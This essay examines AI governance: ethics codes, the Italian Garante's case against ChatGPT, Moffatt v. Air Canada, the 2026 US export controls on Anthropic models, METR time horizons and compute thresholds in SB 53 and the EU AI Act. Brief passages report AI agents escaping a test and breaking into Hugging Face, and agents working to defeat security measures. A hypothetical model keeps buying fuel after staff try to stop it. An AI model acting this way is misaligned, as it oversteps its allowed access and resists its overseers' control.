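Company promises only matter if the people who build the systems act on them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest societies for computing professionals, affects ethical decisions in software development. The study recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

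Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer and answered 11 dilemmas, most adapted from real posts on a programmers' forum. A random half read the ACM code first, while the others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, participants could stay late at work or copy the company's data to a personal drive and continue at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had read the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

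The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who had read the code chose one of the two actions, against 46% of the others, but groups of about fifty are too small to show whether the gap is real. The control group had also just read that ethics mattered at the company, so the study compared a detailed code with a vague one rather than with nothing. The questionnaire recorded only what people said they would do, so it would miss any help a code might give an employee who needs a reason to refuse a manager's order.

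Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests in their answers, and none of them was willing to write similar software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing. Perhaps remembering the scandal put people off, which hints at what might work better. But students who follow such news may be more careful to begin with.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

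Doctors have ethical principles too, and theirs seem to have more force. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked why. By then at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, and many had settled on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argued that AI development lacks four things that make those principles work in medicine:

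- Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders.
- Medicine has centuries of professional history, in which doctors worked out what good practice requires. AI developers come from many fields and have no such shared history.
- Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways of turning a principle into everyday rules, such as ethics committees that review difficult cases.
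- A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose the licence to practise. In most countries a software developer does not need a licence, so there is none to lose.

Mittelstadt also thought that agreement on words like "fairness" hid political disagreements that would surface when somebody had to apply those words. Italy's parties had agreed on their constitution in much the same way. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on workplace conduct, which found that merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

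The main reply is that public promises can become industry norms and later law. According to AiNews, Anthropic hoped that its safety framework would start a "race to the top" in which other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and California passed its law on such frameworks two years later. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

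Medicine moved much more slowly. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and some of the most important rules on research came only in response to the crimes of Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt allowed for this reply, writing that the approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to regulation with clear duties towards the people affected.

He seems to have been too pessimistic about whether promises would become law, though legislators might have acted without those promises. He was more accurate about what the promises contain. California can now penalise a company for breaking its framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework states only that the company "may consider" a pause, a prosecutor has little basis for alleging a violation.

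### ChatGPT before the Italian authorities

Existing laws can bind an AI company even if it has made no promises. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 the service had a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which had applied since 2018.

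The ban worked quickly. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI wrote on 6 and 7 April that it was willing to cooperate, and asked for the ban to be lifted. On 11 April the authority suspended the ban and ordered measures including a campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT used people's data.

The penalty came much later, on 2 November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had given people unclear information. OpenAI had also not checked users' ages or run the campaign ordered in 2023. Chiara (2025) lists breaches of about ten provisions.

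OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it because the Garante was the wrong authority to decide. Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead in cases that affect several EU countries, usually the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority recognised on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had notified OpenAI of formal proceedings.

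The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on those still continuing. The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected the distinction. She held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. Under the Garante's distinction, a court would have to examine the violations before deciding which authority could examine them.

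The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. Colla found the answer in a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. She called the opinion soft law but also an authoritative guide to the regulation. Although the opinion is not binding by itself, it helped to cancel a €15 million fine because it explained a regulation that is. AI principles could influence courts in the same way.

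The judgment does not clear OpenAI of the violations. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress that the court never examined whether the company had complied with the GDPR, PPC Land reports. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only one of its kind in Europe to reach a final decision by an authority.

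OpenAI responded to the urgent ban within days, whereas the fine took nineteen months and then failed in court. Both measures could cover only privacy matters, so the Garante could ask whose data had trained the model and whether children could use it, but had no power to ask whether the model could help someone write a computer virus or whether anyone could shut it down.

### A passenger and a chatbot

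Courts can also apply the ordinary law of negligence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

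The tribunal needed no AI statute or principle of accountability to reach this result. But Moffatt had an easy case to prove, with a written answer, a known loss and an obvious defendant. A job applicant whom an AI system ranks last may never learn that there is anything to sue over. The case was also only between a passenger and an airline, so the judgment placed no duty on whoever had built the chatbot's software.

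### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In 2026, without any AI statute, the US government went further than either court and made a leading developer withdraw two models from public use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order calling for a voluntary framework for government access to new models |
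| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a wide release |
| 1 August | The White House completes the framework but does not publish it |

Under the voluntary framework described in Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government would use classified tests to decide which models were covered. Developers of those models could then give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a basis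 in statute.

Export law, which lets the government control which goods and technology go to foreigners, provided a basis for something similar. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, probably because it is hard to tell a public service's foreign users from its American ones.

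The government had a reasonable case for what it did. Officials faced a model that might help people break into computer systems, and Congress had passed no law for that situation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Legislators writing a statute a few years earlier might not have foreseen the problem.

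The objection is that nobody outside the government could tell what rule Anthropic had broken. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the government apparently acted because Amazon warned that users could bypass the model's safeguards. The government had published no threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release. It had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether the company was a risk to military supply chains, which made it hard to know whether officials were worried about hacking or punishing a company they disliked.

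OpenAI's limited release two weeks later suggests that the effect went beyond Anthropic. The government had only made a request, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Conner (2026) therefore calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. The description seems fair for the summer of 2026, though it rests on two companies over a few weeks. Conner also wrote the think tank's account, so the two pieces are not independent support.

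The framework has remained secret since then. Conner notes that it is unclear which models it covers and who has been allowed to read it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that on 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for information about the framework's contents, participating companies and legal basis. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release anything. Officials may have good reason to hide the tests, since a list of dangerous abilities could help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the companies' names or the legal basis.

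A power like this can bind a company without any stated principle. Italy's Constitutional Court objected to this kind of discretion when it struck down the police permit requirement for leaflets in 1956. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, but other developers learned little about what they should do differently.

Export controls also work much better on some models than on others. The government can order a company to shut down a service that runs on the company's own computers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, for models whose weights are already public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

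### What older law leaves open

Suppose a haulage company lets a general-purpose AI model place its orders, and the model keeps buying fuel after staff try to stop it. The OECD wrote its principle on overriding AI systems for this situation. The company could sue for its losses. A privacy authority could act if the model had misused personal data, and the US government could act if it saw a threat to national security. None of them would have required the developer to show, before selling the model, that customers could stop it.

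Some older laws apply before any harm occurs. Regulators check medical devices and aircraft, including any AI inside them, before anyone uses them. The gap is widest for general-purpose models, which do not belong to any one regulated industry, so older law mostly applies to them after something has gone wrong. Even the Garante's ban, the fastest response by a privacy regulator described here, followed a breach.

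The threat of a lawsuit can still make a developer careful, as the threat of a malpractice claim does with doctors. It works best for harms that are common and easy to trace, like a wrong answer about an airfare. But it works poorly for a rare disaster that could cost more than the company is worth, because a company that cannot pay for all the damage has less reason to prevent it. Most of the Seoul frameworks are about disasters of this kind.

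How the gap is filled may also affect how long it lasts. Companies that face sudden orders under unpublished rules have a reason to want a statute, if only to know what they must do. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but with public disclosure and court review. Such a law would take discretion away from the president who would have to sign it. In Italy, laws that limited the people in power usually took the longest to pass.

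## The speed of AI measured against the speed of law

The councils that Italy's ordinary regions first elected in 1970 were much like the ones the constitution had described in 1948. People had gone without regional government for twenty-two years, but the plan had not become obsolete. By contrast, a rule on AI that starts even a few years late may have to cover systems that nobody had in mind when legislators wrote it. The harm from delay therefore depends on how fast AI changes. The best-known measurement of that speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

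### What a time horizon measures

METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones they complete. Skilled people attempt the same tasks, and METR times them. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance p that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

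p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. If t equals h, p is one half. The time horizon is thus the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. People often misread it as the time for which a model can work alone. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task in far less time, and it fails at such tasks as often as it succeeds.

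In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, had already found that pace in METR's previous update, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024. It included a forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, took up a large share of computing. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best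 score on the group's own index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

### The limits of the task set

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

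METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few such tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need to complete them. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

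Cotra's forecast illustrates how hard the trend is to read. In January Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought that guess much too low. November's figure of 27 hours looks close to the original guess but comes from different tasks, so nobody can score the forecast cleanly.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up may not extend beyond such work. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

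*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections start from Epoch AI's index, so they don't test METR's measurements directly, and the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Real work involves unclear instructions and half-finished code, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks is probably a better guide to the direction of change than to what a company can hand over to a model today.

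### Sixteen months in doublings

The EU postponed the duties it imposes on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because technical standards were late. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise about 22-fold during those sixteen months, from 27 hours to nearly 600, or about fifteen working weeks. An error of 10% in the doubling time would make the rise anything from 16-fold to 31-fold.

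METR does not measure the narrow job done by a program that ranks job applicants, so this figure does not mean the program has become 22 times more dangerous. The figure is a better guide to what might replace the program. By December 2027 the firm in Bologna could have an AI agent that writes the advertisement, searches for candidates, interviews them and drafts the rejections. A manager would find it much harder to oversee all that than to check a ranking. Such an agent would be built on a general-purpose model, and the EU's duties for those models have applied since 2025.

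The same sum for other delays shows how much depends on the assumed rate.

| Delay | Length | Rise if horizons double every 7 months | Rise if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's decision to postpone | 8 months | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Postponement for AI in regulated products | 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| Postponement for high-risk uses | 16 months | 5-fold | 22-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to adoption | 38 months | 43-fold | 1,500-fold |
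| Median of the well-known Italian provisions | 22 years | About 225 billion-fold | About 12 billion trillion-fold |

The last row is meaningless because it would give models a time horizon more than two billion times the age of the universe. Time horizons are defined by how long tasks take people, and no person could attempt a task that long. The two columns in that row also differ by a factor of about fifty billion, although METR has published both growth rates within two years. Shortages of chips, power or money could slow the trend long before then, and AI that speeds up AI research could make it steeper. Even the row for 38 months extrapolates far beyond the data. The only responsible claim about a 22-year wait for an AI rule is that the rule would concern a technology nobody can now describe.

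### Rules age faster too

Rapid change in AI makes delay more harmful, but it also makes laws go out of date sooner. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the institutions were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on such models. Had they passed the proposal within a year, Europe would have had a law sooner, but the lack of duties for general-purpose models would have been a major gap in it.

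The technical details in a law go out of date fastest. In 1986 the US Congress gave emails weaker privacy protection once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days, because people then downloaded their mail and rarely left it on a server. Within twenty years people were keeping all their email there. A legal test for shutting down an AI model could become outdated in the same way. An inspector in 2026 might press a stop button and check that a model halts on the developer's computers. That would show little about whether the same button could stop a later model whose copies run in several companies' data centres and pass work to one another.

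### The compute threshold in SB 53

California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and a small company can see immediately that it is exempt. But the threshold may already be going out of date. It is only a proxy for dangerous abilities, and it works as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute.

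On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A company can therefore release one of the world's best models without reaching California's 10^26 threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms.

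The law probably still covers Anthropic, because it applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news very bad for any treaty that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

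Many of the company's other models may be exempt, though, because the main duties in SB 53 apply model by model. The framework has to cover frontier models, and the developer must publish a report when it releases a new one. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations requires neither, even if it outperforms an older model trained with twice as many. The definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. It does not mention the computing used for a larger model whose answers helped to train a smaller one. A newer company whose models all fall below the threshold has no duties under the law.

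Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies would deliberately stay just below the threshold. Anthropic's figures suggest that a company can end up there just by becoming more efficient. For example, using Nesov's guesses, if a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26, which is at the threshold but not above it.

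Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve. If they want to catch only the few leading developers, they may have to raise it as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

### How California and the EU can change the number

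SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes. The legislature must then pass a new law to adopt them. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon rises tenfold between reviews. A newly introduced bill would cap the share of computing that the largest laboratories devote to AI that improves itself. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust those caps every quarter.

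The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so many Claude models that fall below California's threshold are probably still above the EU's. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can also place an individual model below the threshold in the stricter category if the model's abilities or reach justify that. This second power is more useful when a small model turns out to be unusually capable, because the Commission can apply the stricter rules to that model without applying them to every other model of its size.

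A better compute figure would not fix every gap. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe, so an alarming intrusion can fit none of them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the EU's reporting duty also has gaps, and that regulators would need to interpret it in light of its purpose to cover similar cases.

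### When to act

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car that worried most about dust from untarred roads. Since governments would often be wrong, he wanted them to prefer decisions whose errors they could notice and correct cheaply, rather than regulate everything early.

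The legal scholar Gary Marchant called the mismatch between the pace of technology and the pace of law the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down.

That seems right about full statutes. But the EU's postponement and the US export controls on two Anthropic models show that officials can act quickly when they want the result and already have the power to produce it. The pacing problem exists partly because officials don't always want to act, and better drafting won't change that.

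One argument for waiting is that bad rules can last a long time. Italy's 1939 law against migration to the cities lasted until 1961. A premature AI rule could force companies to run useless tests for years, which large developers could afford more easily than their smaller rivals. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies but acting late leaves people exposed. California responded with the disclosure duties in SB 53, an approach that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

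The opposing case rests on irreversible harms. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall the copies. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that if one choice is permanent and more information is coming, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the other choice open.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a harm of 100 if it is not, and that there is a 5% chance it is unsafe. Publishing now has an average value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it seems worthwhile. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 8. The developer would publish only if the model is safe, for an average value of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so testing first is better.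 But if the year passes and nobody learns anything, publishing then has an average value of only 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6, less than publishing immediately.

The same reasoning can support waiting to regulate, if rules are hard to repeal and evidence is arriving quickly. The two camps disagree mostly about which mistake is harder to reverse, and whether anyone is using the time to learn. The harm from published model weights looks harder to reverse than a rule on publishing them. A bad decision by software that ranks job applicants harms a person, but a court can award compensation and the employer can change the software, so the case for getting the standard right first is stronger. The EU's postponement is easier to defend if the standards bodies use the sixteen months to finish and test their work.

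California's experience partly supports both sides. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. The same objection applies to SB 53, and Anthropic's figures support it. But waiting for evidence also had drawbacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the first. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face break-in.

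### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the law should be once a government has decided to regulate AI. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test a model for certain dangerous abilities by a set procedure. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct it wants, but enforcing them takes more skill and money.

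They recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. As knowledge improves, more of the principles should become rules. The advice depends on three assumptions: that the risks are changing fast and nobody understands them well, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

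Unlike the OECD's principles, these would be legally binding. A government that cites the recommendation to support a voluntary text has adopted only the easiest part of the recommendation. Developers may know the most about safety and still have reasons to choose a weak version of it, which is why the close supervision matters.

California has moved quickly in roughly the recommended direction. In 2025 legislators met objections to SB 53 by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a review in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures. The resulting proposals appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even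 stronger* (2026). Under them the state, instead of the companies, would set the baseline standards. It would also require continuing independent oversight and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Independent audits were back among the governor's proposals fourteen months after he signed SB 53, though the proposals are still only recommendations.

### Three designs for keeping a rule current

Legislators can build updating into a statute in several ways. The table compares three.

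| Design | What the statute fixes | What it leaves open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad duty with regulator guidance | The aim, who must meet it, and the penalty | Which tests and safeguards are good enough | It depends on a skilled and willing regulator |
| Threshold with a power to amend | What to measure, and a starting number | The number | The measurement can stop tracking the danger |
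| Rule that expires unless renewed | A detailed rule and an end date | Whether the rule continues, and in what form | A good rule can lapse through deadlock |

The broad duty in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 has been successful. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the regulator issues codes of practice for particular hazards. An employer may depart from an approved code but must then show that it met the duty another way. Parliament has not had to rewrite the duty for each new machine. The duty works because inspectors can enter a workplace, understand what they see and prosecute. A reluctant authority can leave a broad duty unenforced, as the Court of Cassation did with Article 21 of Italy's constitution in 1950.

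Amending a threshold is faster than passing a new statute, and companies always know which number applies. But if training compute stops predicting what a model can do, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 brings in many harmless models and may still miss a dangerous one. Kaplan discusses using pretraining loss instead, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so unlike compute, it accounts for better algorithms. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, and Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A legislature would therefore do better to let the regulator change the measure as well as the number, although this gives the regulator a more political choice.

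An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it favours those who want no rule. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents did not have to win a vote on repeal. A governing party like the one that stalled Italy's regions could use such a clause to let a rule lapse by not acting. By contrast, the Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold lasts five years and is then extended automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

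The designs can also be combined to offset each other's weaknesses. A legislature could permanently require developers to keep a model stoppable and let only the official shutdown test expire, say every two years. If the regulator failed to renew the test, developers would still owe the duty and would probably press for a new test so they could be certain how to comply. The regulator would need engineers who could write a new test every two years, but Italy gave its two AI authorities no new money when it gave them new powers in October 2026.
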